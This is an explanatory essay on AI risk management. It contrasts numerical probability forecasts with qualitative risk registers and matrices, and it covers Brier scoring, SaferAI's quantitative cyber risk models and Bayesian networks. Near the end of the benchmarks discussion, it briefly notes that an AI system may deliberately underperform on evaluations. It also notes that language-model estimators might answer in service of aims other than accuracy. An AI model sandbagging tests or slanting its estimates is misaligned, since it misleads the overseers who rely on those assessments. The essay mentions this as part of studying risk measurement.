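# Numerical Probabilities and Qualitative Risk Registers in AI Risk Management

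## Risk registers, probability forecasts and how each is judged

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and deciding how to respond. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the severity of their outcomes. An organisation that builds, deploys or regulates AI can write the likelihood as a word ("unlikely") or as a number ("8%"). Touzet and colleagues observe that many organisations rely on words and rating scales, partly because the science of measuring AI is still underdeveloped.

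Take an invented case. A housing agency plans to let an AI assistant answer tenants' questions, and the assistant needs access to tenants' files. It might show one tenant's private data to another. The agency keeps a risk register, a list of its risks with a likelihood, a severity, an owner and a planned response for each. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | A tenant's question leads the assistant to open another tenant's file, and private data reach the wrong person |
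| Likelihood | Unlikely |
| Severity | Major |
| Rating | Amber |
| Owner | Head of tenant services |
| Response | Limit the assistant to the file of the tenant who is logged in; audit its answers monthly |

A forecaster would write the same worry differently:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, the agency will report to the privacy regulator at least one incident in which the assistant disclosed the personal data of 100 or more tenants. Probability: 8%.

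The forecast has a precise event, a deadline and a probability, but a leak that affects 99 tenants wouldn't count, and the forecast doesn't make anyone responsible for preventing one. The register entry covers leaks of every size and makes a manager responsible, but it has no deadline, and two colleagues might never agree on whether "unlikely" was right.

### The parts of a register and a matrix

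The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a register template for cybersecurity, and a similar one would work for any type of risk. NIST's guidance, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), builds each risk description from an asset, a threat to it, a weakness the threat could exploit, and the resulting harm. Other columns list the risk's category, likelihood, impact, and "exposure" (likelihood multiplied by impact). The table only summarizes each risk, and a longer record contains the analysis and history. The Praxis Framework's *Risk Register*, a template for project managers, separates the owner, who manages the risk, from the "actionee", who carries out the response. It also has a status field, so staff can close an entry once the danger has passed or the event has happened and they have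 dealt with it.

The word "amber" comes from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. In the usual procedure, which Wall (2011) describes in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, experts assign a risk to one category on each side, and the cell where the two meet gives the rating. Designers colour the cells from green in the low corner to red in the high one, and often print a score in each. Most multiply the two category numbers to get the score, but a US Army matrix that Wall reproduces adds 0.4 times the likelihood rank to 0.6 times the severity rank. On that matrix, a risk that is "unlikely" (rank 2 of 5) and "serious" (rank 3 of 4) scores 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6, and its cell is yellow.

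The Queensland Government's *ICT Risk matrix*, which covers information technology projects and systems, rates an "unlikely" risk with "major" consequences as "medium", as does the matrix in the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*. The rating determines what people have to do. In Queensland, staff may accept a low risk and manage it routinely, while a medium risk needs specific responsibility and treatment. Senior managers review high risks every quarter and extreme risks every month.

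Australian federal agencies must assess certain uses of AI in this way by 15 December 2026. Under current rules from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), if a team rates every risk low, it can ask an approving officer to end the assessment there, but a single medium or high rating leads to a full assessment. These first ratings are for inherent risk, which the DTA's *Inherent risk assessment* defines as the level before any new controls. Residual risk is the level that remains after them. If assessors disagree about a rating, they must choose the higher one, and the highest rating in any category becomes the rating for the whole project. The housing agency's one amber entry would therefore lead to a full assessment. Its 8% forecast is incomplete until the forecaster states whether they are assuming that the login restriction is in place.

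### Ordinal scales and the three styles of assessment

The categories on each side of a matrix form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but no fixed distance between them. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, a public list of the most serious risks to the country, scores likelihood from 1 to 5. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* gives the bands behind the scores: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Each boundary is five times the one before, so a risk with a score of 3 is about five times as likely as one with a score of 2, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explained for the 2023 edition. A risk with a score of 4 is roughly 25 times as likely as one with a score of 2. On Queensland's five-rank scale, rank 2 covers 6–25% and rank 4 covers 51–75%, so the same two steps multiply the likelihood by only about four, a difference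 that arithmetic on the ranks alone would miss.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* distinguishes three types of assessment. A qualitative assessment uses levels without numbers, such as "low", "moderate" and "high". A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment. The housing agency's 8% is twice as large as 4% wherever it appears, and if a leak would cost $3 million, the agency can calculate an expected loss of $240,000 and compare it with the price of a better filter. A semi-quantitative assessment uses bins, scales or representative numbers that have meaning only within the scheme. NIST's example is a score from 0 to 100, divided into five bins (0–15, 16–35, 36–70, 71–85 and 86–100). Scores of 36 and 70 differ significantly despite sharing a bin, while the difference between 70 and 71 is minor although it crosses a bin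 boundary.

Touzet and colleagues class the UK register as semi-quantitative. Its analysts start with percentages and then convert them into scores from 1 to 5. A register can also list plain probabilities in its likelihood column, so an organisation can use numbers without giving up its register. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the AI developers that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them choose the format. Its examples of acceptable formats range from "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high" to a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

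NIST expects assessors to attach a time frame, whatever style of assessment they use. The UK register uses two years for malicious acts, because such threats change quickly, and five years for everything else. The choice of period can change the result considerably. If the housing agency's chance of a reportable leak stayed at 8% a year, and each year were independent of the others, its chance of at least one leak in five years would be 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. That five-year figure would fall in the top band of the UK scale, though 8% over a single year is rated "unlikely" in Queensland.

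### Scoring a forecast

Once the deadline has passed, the forecaster can code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the mean of the squared differences between the probabilities and these outcomes. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to every question always gives 0.25. Some writers add the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score for a yes-or-no question. *Scoring and Calibration*, an online guide for engineers who measure risk, uses this doubled version, so a 70% forecast of something that then happens scores 0.18 rather than 0.09.

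The housing agency's 8% would score 0.0064 after a year without a leak and 0.8464 after a year with one. Neither score would show whether 8% was a good estimate, since events with an 8% chance sometimes happen. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts, which can be assessed separately for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

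A forecaster can have the first without the second. Suppose an organisation lists ten possible incidents for the coming year, and one occurs. Forecaster A gave each incident a 10% probability. Forecaster B gave 55% to the one that occurred and 5% to each of the others. Forecaster C gave 55% to an incident that did not occur and 5% to each of the others.

| Forecaster | Probability for the incident that occurred | Probabilities for the other nine | Expected number of incidents | Brier score |
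|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% each | 1 | 0.09 |
| B | 55% | 5% each | 1 | 0.0225 |
| C | 5% | 55% for one, 5% for eight | 1 | 0.1225 |

A's nine small errors contribute 0.01 each and the one large error contributes 0.81, for a total of 0.90 and a mean of 0.09. B's nine small errors contribute 0.0025 each and the large one contributes 0.2025, for a total of 0.225 and a mean of 0.0225. All three forecasters expected exactly one incident, and exactly one occurred. A's calibration on this batch is perfect, but A's forecasts don't help a manager with the budget to prevent one incident decide which to choose. B's forecasts rank the right one highest. C's would have directed the budget to the wrong one, and C scores worse than A, who gave every incident the same probability.

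The Brier skill score puts such comparisons on one scale. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast, often a simple historical average. With A as the reference, B's skill score is 1 − 0.0225/0.09 = 0.75, and C's is about −0.36.

Ten events are far too few to establish anyone's calibration. None of the nine incidents that B rated at 5% occurred, but if the incidents were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, there would still be a 63% chance of that result. According to *Scoring and Calibration*, forecasts near 50% can be checked quickly, whereas forecasts of 99% may take hundreds of cases. The same is true of very low probabilities, where the gravest AI risks lie.

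### Why a bare label has no score

Calculating a Brier score involves subtracting a forecast probability from the outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, so a risk label with no agreed numerical meaning can't be given a Brier score or checked for calibration. Queensland partly solves this by defining "unlikely" as 6–25%. If assessors gave that label to 100 unrelated risks and 40 of them happened, anyone could show that the assessors' estimates were too low. The Digital Transformation Agency's AI matrix uses the same word without a range, so the same result wouldn't show whether its assessors were wrong.

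A scorer also cannot work out a label's missing probability range afterwards from how people ordinarily use the word. The UK guide and the local version in Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) both use "High" for a likelihood of 5–25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a news report on the UK register, labels the same range "highly unlikely". Neither label is wrong, because they come from different scales. "Highly unlikely" belongs to a yardstick that British intelligence analysts use for all kinds of judgement, as The Record, a cybersecurity news site, explains. "High" means high relative to the other risks in the register, which the Cabinet Office notes are all relatively improbable.

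A colour is even less like a forecast, because it combines likelihood with severity. Nine of the 25 cells in Queensland's matrix are "medium", and they cover every likelihood from "rare" to "almost certain".

Another way to judge a register is to ask whether a second team would arrive at the same ratings. NIST warns that experts who rely on their own experience may reach significantly different results unless each level has a clear definition or good examples. It also finds that ratings are easier to reproduce when assessors write down their reasons and combine levels using a fixed table. An auditor can also check whether every risk has an owner and whether the planned response took place, neither of which a Brier score measures.

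### Three positions

The 8% may reflect randomness, the chance variation that would remain even if the agency understood its assistant perfectly. It may also reflect ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), the missing knowledge that tests and experience could supply. Touzet and colleagues argue that uncertainty about advanced AI is mostly ignorance, because historical data are lacking, outside researchers have little access to the models, and developers produce models through training rather than by designing their internal logic.

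Specialists hold three broad positions on how to record such uncertainty. Some, including Touzet and colleagues, favour explicit probabilities wherever people can produce them. Others defend qualitative registers and labels. A third group prefers bands (stated ranges such as 1% to 5%) or formal measures other than a single probability.

The disagreement is partly about the evidence on how much information people lose when they put a risk into words and matrix cells, and on how accurate numerical forecasts have been, both for AI and for other subjects. It is also about whether anyone can give a meaningful probability to a catastrophe that has never happened. Even a well-calibrated number may be of little use to an organisation that would have made the same decision without it.

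## The case for explicit probabilities, and how an AI risk model produces them

The first argument for numerical probabilities is that nobody can prove a qualitative label wrong. SaferAI, an organisation that studies and rates how AI companies manage risk, wants predictions that can be proven wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of a risk model that predicts AI will increase damage from cyberattacks tenfold. If yearly damage then stays level, analysts know they need to review the model. They would have much less to check if the model had predicted only that damage would rise "significantly".

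Numbers also help people find out where they disagree. Two managers at the housing agency might both call a leak "unlikely" while one means 4% and the other 30%. If they break the leak into steps and put a probability on each, they may find that they agree about how often tenants ask questions that call for a file, and disagree only about how often the assistant opens the wrong file, which they could test. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, publish highly uncertain figures partly so that other experts can object to a particular one.

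With a number, the agency can also work out what a safeguard is worth. If a filter cut the yearly chance of the $3 million leak from 20% to 8%, it would save an expected $360,000 a year and pay for itself if it cost less than that. On Queensland's scale, the leak would be "unlikely" with or without the filter.

A regulator or company can set a risk threshold, the highest probability or expected size of harm it will accept, and compare a numerical estimate with it, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which require certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Murray and colleagues object that ability is only a source of risk, so a developer who measures nothing else can't tell how much the safeguards reduce harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that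 many developers' cyber thresholds depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by SaferAI on the forum LessWrong, adds that companies can easily revise such thresholds when they become inconvenient.

None of these arguments requires precise numbers. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, defines a measurement as a reduction in uncertainty expressed as a quantity. An expert who narrows a probability from between 0 and 100% to between 5% and 30% has therefore measured something. Touzet and colleagues, who also work at SaferAI, do not claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones. They warn that people give figures too much weight, especially precise-looking ones, and that an estimate is only as good as its assumptions.

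### The estimate behind "sufficient"

SaferAI also argues that companies inevitably estimate risk, even when they decline to write numbers down. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about its ratings of AI companies, it describes a conversation its staff have had many times. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak, because a threat that could kill more than a million people seems quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5%. When the first person asks whether 5% is acceptable, the other says yes, because it would be hard to reduce the risk much further and holding back would be at least as risky.

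In SaferAI's view, a company that calls its safeguards sufficient has still judged how likely harm is and what likelihood is acceptable. Because it hasn't published those judgements, outsiders can't challenge them. SaferAI suspects that some developers already make such estimates but keep them private "because numbers seem unserious".

The argument is sound, but it shows only that a company has an upper limit in mind for the risk. A company that would refuse to release a model at a 5% chance of catastrophe, and then releases it, must believe that the chance is below 5%. It need not have a view on whether the chance is 1% or 0.001%. Outsiders would still learn a lot from seeing that upper limit, and they could ask what evidence supports it.

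*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by SaferAI's Siméon Campos and colleagues, adapts methods from other industries to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat AI risks, and to govern the whole effort. Companies would first choose a numerical risk tolerance, then set capability thresholds, each with safeguards strong enough to keep the estimated risk below that tolerance. Other industries' methods have so far had little use in advanced AI, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and SaferAI had to assemble its own six-step procedure for estimating the risk.

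### From a scenario to a sum

The analysts begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations from their example lists. They remove implausible combinations (amateurs rarely attack well-guarded defence targets) and favour those that have been common. They look for scenarios in which AI might make attacks better, more numerous or possible for the first time. After several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts, they keep nine scenarios.

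Second, the analysts break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They then divide an attempt into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 broad aims. A step goes into the risk model only if its failure would stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the one before it did, and the analysts multiply these chances to get the probability that the attempt succeeds.

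Here is an invented example with four unnamed steps:

| Factor | Without AI | AI doubles the chance of step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 5 | 5 |
| Step 1 succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Step 2 succeeds | 40% | 40% |
| Step 3 succeeds | 25% | 50% |
| Step 4 succeeds | 40% | 40% |
| Whole sequence succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 20 |
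| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $40 million |

The total is a product, so doubling any one factor doubles it. Better AI can at most double the total by improving a step that already succeeds half the time, but could quadruple it by improving step 3. The least likely steps are therefore bottlenecks, and a defender deciding which AI abilities to worry about would look at them first.

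There is no single correct way to divide a scenario. Finer steps are easier to match with evidence, but Murray and colleagues note that such steps also force analysts to specify one route and miss others that an expert might have considered implicitly. Halstead and Righetti chose different factors in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the research organisation GovAI's risk model of self-spreading malicious software. They separate attackers' ability from their willingness to act, and then estimate the damage.

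The third step is to estimate a baseline for every factor, using attackers who make little or no use of AI. SaferAI bases these estimates on threat reports, past cases and other statistics, and an expert reviews each risk model. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three false numbers.

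Next, the analysts need measurements of AI that they can connect to the factors. They call these key risk indicators, and for now they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. From more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, they chose Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and selected five from each benchmark to represent rising levels of ability.

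### Asking experts about uplift

The fifth step is to estimate uplift, the change that AI makes to each factor. Experts see a task and assume that it is the hardest one an AI system can solve reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate the probability that attackers with full access to the system would complete a given step of the attack.

SaferAI collected the answers with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert makes private estimates, the group discusses them, each expert privately revises, and the analysts combine the revised figures. The discussion lets experts discover that they have read a question differently, and because they revise privately, nobody has to agree with the group.

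For each factor, an expert gives a three-point estimate (a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values) and states how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. One expert might give a step a 25% chance, with limits of 10% and 50% and 80% confidence in that range. If another expert gave the same three numbers with only 50% confidence, the analysts would draw a wider curve for that person. The confidence question is meant to reduce overconfidence, which is common when people choose ranges.

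SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the cyber study, and nine accepted. Superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion. The experts worked on one scenario, in which a skilled criminal group extorts money from small companies. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates per round. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

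The experts' answers were uneven. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average also gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One participant gave an estimate a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently ignoring the baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. Experts' estimates also differed much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't go above 100%.

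### Combining uncertain estimates

In the final step, the analysts combine the estimates into a total. They could simply multiply everyone's best guesses, but the answer would be too low whenever a factor has a long upper tail. Suppose an expert thinks that $2 million is the most likely damage from a successful attack, with limits of $1 million and $9 million. SaferAI fits such quantities to a PERT distribution, a curve with the mean

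(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the limits and m is the most likely value. Here the mean is (1 + 8 + 9)/6 = $3 million, so ten successes a year would cost an average of $30 million rather than $20 million. (In practice, the analysts calculate a and b from the expert's range and stated confidence.) For probabilities they use beta distributions, flexible curves that stay between 0 and 1.

Monte Carlo simulation combines these curves. A computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, records the total and repeats this thousands of times. One run might have 80 attackers, 4 attempts each, a 1% chance of success and $1.5 million per success, for a total of $4.8 million. Another might have 150 attackers, 6 attempts each, a 4% chance of success and $3 million per success, for a total of $108 million. Each run takes all its values from one expert, chosen at random. An expert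 who is pessimistic about every factor therefore produces some very high totals, and the disagreement between experts remains visible in the result.

If a tenth of the totals exceeded $100 million, there would be a 10% chance that average annual damage is more than $100 million. The chance of that much damage next year could be different, because the simulation samples only the experts' uncertainty about the factors and leaves out random variation from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the cyber paper that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

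### Language models as estimators

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than SaferAI could get from people. For eight of the nine, it used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. To vary the answers, it gave the model five invented identities with different backgrounds in security. It prompted the model to work out which skills a benchmark task requires, set a plausible range, look for over- or underconfidence, and compare the result with what happens in the real world. A human expert then checked all the uplift values for implausible ones.

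In SaferAI's tests, the estimators could tell from a description roughly how hard a Cybench task was. They generally gave higher uplift for harder tasks, and their answers changed sensibly when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger. The trends in their estimates and the reasons they gave closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. When SaferAI described the same AI systems by their scores on one benchmark and then on the other, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

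In the scenario that the nine human experts had also estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps accumulate when the factors are multiplied, and the increase in total risk that the experts estimated was in some cases more than ten times the language model's figure. The language model also gave narrower ranges, and its estimates of uplift were sometimes lower for an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt stated that the system could solve all the easier ones too.

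None of these tests compared an estimate with what later happened. They show that the language model is fairly consistent and agrees with people on some questions, but those people may also be wrong.

### What the nine cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected annual damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. All four factors contributed to the increases. Their shares varied by scenario, but attempts per attacker never contributed most.

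Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and extortion of large companies. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would hinder or mislead such skilled attackers. But some of the fall occurred because the language model often replaced baseline ranges that had long upper tails with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean. In the invented example, replacing limits of $1 million and $9 million with $1.5 million and $3 million would reduce the mean from $3 million to about $2.1 million, even with the best guess unchanged at $2 million. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

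The results from human experts are more informative, though they cover only one scenario. Expected damage rose with AI ability. So did the uncertainty, because the experts had seen what current systems could do but had to imagine stronger ones. Compared with no AI, late-2025 AI also reversed which of two steps was the greater obstacle to attackers. A defender who had planned around the old bottleneck would want to know about this change, whatever the total damage in dollars.

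Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The scenarios also leave out two things that a decision-maker would need, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences don't change. In the invented table, AI adds $20 million a year, but it would add only about $5 million if an AI company's safeguards denied useful help to three-quarters of attackers. The method can include a factor for safeguards, but the first nine models don't, so they can't yet be used to estimate the effect of an AI company's safeguards.

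### Dependence and missing scenarios

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The writers include leading developers of SaferAI's method and of its main alternative, and they are frank about the weaknesses of both.

One weakness is that, although SaferAI's experts take the previous step's success into account, the simulation treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as unrelated. But an attack that works will attract more attackers. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, 50 attackers each have a 1% chance per attempt, and in the other, 150 attackers each have a 3% chance. The averages are still 100 attackers and 2%. With five attempts each and $2 million per success, the first future costs $5 million a year and the second $45 million,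 for an average of $25 million. Multiplying the averages gives only $20 million.

AI abilities also tend to rise together, so a system that exceeds expectations on one step will probably do so on others. Statisticians can link factors with copulas, functions that control how variables move together without changing the curve for each one. But someone has to estimate the strength of every link, and there are ten possible links among five factors and 45 among ten. SaferAI has left copulas out because it isn't clear that badly estimated links would be better than none.

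Missing scenarios are harder to fix. Nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and the selection favours attacks that have been common before. Murray and colleagues defend this for forecasts of the next 12 months, when they expect new kinds of attack to be a small share of the risk, but the defence is weaker over longer periods. Workshop participants suggested treating many current models as lower bounds on total risk, which can help people compare safeguards but can't show that an AI system is safe enough. Rare, extreme losses also tend to get too little weight, because experts state their uncertainty about the average and find it hard to imagine extreme outcomes.

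The total may not even be a lower bound. Omitting scenarios and extreme losses lowers it, but assuming that defenders do not adapt and AI safeguards always fail raises it. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

### Experts, benchmarks and the lack of outcomes

The method needs people who understand both AI and the field where harm might occur, and few people do. Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse for biology than for cybersecurity. Workshop participants considered superforecasters as partial substitutes but doubted whether their skill would carry over to highly technical questions. Language models are cheap and plentiful, but Jackson and colleagues point out that using them to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular. As the models become more capable, they might share the blind spots of the systems they assess, or give answers that serve some aim other than accuracy.

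A critic of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that the experts should be answering such narrow questions. He thought they would forecast better if they saw everything known about an AI system and estimated the yearly damage directly. They could then allow for factors the risk model omits, such as companies improving their defences after heavy losses or governments stepping in. He added that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about the model, and that the organisers have hidden this disagreement by choosing the model themselves.

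SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may each be imagining a different scenario. It cited three studies from 1988 to 1996, which a standard textbook treats as evidence that breaking a question down improves the estimates. It also argued that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. But it conceded that the gain from better answers might be lost when the analysts combine them, and it has not yet compared the two approaches on the same question. Until someone does, there is a stronger case that breaking a question down makes a forecast easier to explain and check than that it makes the forecast accurate.

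Relying on benchmarks creates further problems. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, which matters in several of the scenarios, and some experts told SaferAI that the task in a question had little to do with the step they were estimating. The critic thought that benchmark scores were of little use for judging the likely impact of Mythos Preview, a recent Anthropic model. The results also depend on which benchmark is used. In the human estimates, risk rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. An AI system may also score below its real ability, either because testers fail to elicit that ability or because the system deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues warn that this would lower the estimates in every risk model at once.

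It is therefore important to compare the predictions with events, as the advocates' own argument about being proved wrong implies. SaferAI has not yet done so. Security companies would probably notice a tenfold increase, but they might not be able to identify the cause, since AI, attackers and defenders all change at the same time. Jackson and colleagues add that the no-AI baseline is disappearing as attackers make AI part of their work in ways that outsiders can't see. For catastrophes, which the risk model is meant to prevent, there are no outcomes to compare with the predictions.

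Researchers can run more limited checks, such as uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before such studies begin. Analysts can also vary one input at a time. If doubling a factor hardly changes the total, an error in that factor matters little. If the ranking of the factors stays the same across different groups of experts, the risk model is at least stable, though neither result would show that the model is right.

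### The Bayesian-network alternative

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* deals more directly with dependence by proposing Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which ones influence others. Each node has a table of probabilities for its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When evidence about one node arrives, a program updates the probabilities of all the connected nodes.

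Two nodes in a risk model might be whether AI produces attack material of expert quality and whether an attack succeeds. If the chance of expert quality is 40%, and attacks succeed 30% of the time with such material and 10% without it, the overall chance of success is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 18%. If new tests raise the estimated chance of expert quality to 80%, the overall chance of success rises to 26%. This would trigger a response if a regulator had set a risk threshold of 25%.

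An investigator can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its likely causes. With the original figures, learning that an attack had succeeded would raise the probability of expert-quality material from 40% to 0.12/0.18, or about 67%. SaferAI also stores its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but it simplified them to calculate the chance of a complete attack, so they don't support arbitrary queries of this kind.

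Jackson and colleagues propose building networks around the conditions that decide whether a threat crosses a risk threshold, including defences, instead of following individual attacks. One node for AI ability could influence many others, so the abilities would rise together. Where data are scarce, experts would supply probabilities, each weighted as if it came from a certain number of observations, so their influence would shrink as real data accumulate. For example, an expert's estimate of 30% with a weight of ten counts as three successes in ten trials. If researchers then observe eight successes in twenty real trials, the combined estimate is 11 out of 30, or about 37%.

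One drawback is that the network needs more numbers. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, and experts who struggled with 50 estimates would have to supply or approximate them. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other. And if the probabilities are poor, the program will spread their errors through the network.

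Workshop participants did not choose between the two methods and generally expected the field to need several risk models built on different assumptions, like those climate scientists and weather forecasters already use. Two models might give widely different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which of two safeguards would prevent more harm, and that could be enough to decide where to spend money. A regulator who had to certify that an AI system stayed below a risk threshold would also need the estimated totals to be right, or at least reliably too high.

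## The case for qualitative registers and labels

People who prefer words to probabilities may be claiming that nobody can produce a meaningful number, that the number would mislead its readers, or that producing it would take more effort than it is worth. Writers often conflate these claims, but each can be true without the others. A shopkeeper could easily work out how often customers trip on the front step, and still be right to repair the step instead. A guess at the chance of human extinction is easy to make, but it may be worthless.

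### Cheap assessment and useful discussion

The simplest reason to keep using qualitative labels is cost. The housing agency's register might have thirty entries, from data leaks to a supplier's bankruptcy. SaferAI spent eight weeks and $10,000 on a single cyber scenario, and at that price thirty would cost $300,000. Many entries don't need that effort, because the response makes sense whatever the probability.

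Julian Talbot, a security risk consultant who has also helped build software for making risk matrices, gives an invented example in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017). Assessors consider the risk that a worker will slip on water from a leaking kitchen pipe and suffer a minor injury. They first call it "unlikely", which on their scale means under 35%. They then find more than seven such accidents in ten years in the incident reports and change the likelihood to "possible". They also raise the severity because they realise that an internal committee would investigate. The overall rating moves from "very low" to "low", but this hardly matters because a plumber is cheap.

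The example is better evidence for quick assessment than for qualitative labels. A count of past accidents corrected the assessors' first impression, but they turned the count back into a label. They could have used the number itself, since seven accidents in ten years imply about a 50% chance of at least one in a given year, if accidents happen independently.

Talbot also values the discussion that a matrix prompts, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. He wants each entry to name a consequence, an asset, a source and an event, because "compromise of sensitive information" could mean espionage, a briefcase stolen from a car or an email to the wrong person, and each needs a different response. *The Matrix Reloaded*, a guide from the safety consultancy Risktec, also says that matrices promote discussion and a common understanding of risks, but warns that people can use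 them to justify a decision they have already made. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), who criticise matrices in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, still accept that they can usefully promote discussion.

The evidence that qualitative registers and labels have benefits such as prompting discussion is mostly professional experience. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, complains that there is little research on such benefits. *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies*, a case study of a very large project, found that the risk framework and the consultants who ran it determined what counted as a risk. Some uncertainties were left out after people disagreed about them, and those may have been the ones that most needed discussion. Discussion also doesn't require qualitative labels. SaferAI's experts discussed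 their numerical estimates, which gave them specific figures to disagree about.

Talbot's main answer to critics of the risk matrix is that they study it in isolation. Tony Cox, the best known of these critics, showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Talbot accepts this but says that competent assessors also use threat assessments and past data, and that under the international standard ISO 31000 they choose responses at a later stage. The matrix only sorts risks into rough groups. Cox himself recommended using matrices with caution and careful explanation rather than abolishing them.

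This defence works where managers treat the rating as a starting point. In Queensland and in Australian federal agencies, however, the rating determines which reviews follow, so a wrong rating can lead to the wrong reviews.

### False precision and hidden ignorance

Even a number that takes little effort to produce can do harm if people trust it too much. Talbot (2023), in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, mocks assessments that give risks to three decimal places and warns that small changes in a model's inputs can greatly change its output. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

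But a label can also hide ignorance, because it usually doesn't show how much the assessor knows. The housing agency's "unlikely" might come from ten years of incident reports or from a guess made in a meeting, and a reader can't tell which. A decimal may instead exaggerate what the assessor knows. A sentence about the evidence would make either less misleading. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that discrimination and violations of human rights are hard to capture even on qualitative scales.

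### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction

The claim that numbers are unavailable is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They object only to this use, and think that such estimates may help companies and that forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects can help governments.

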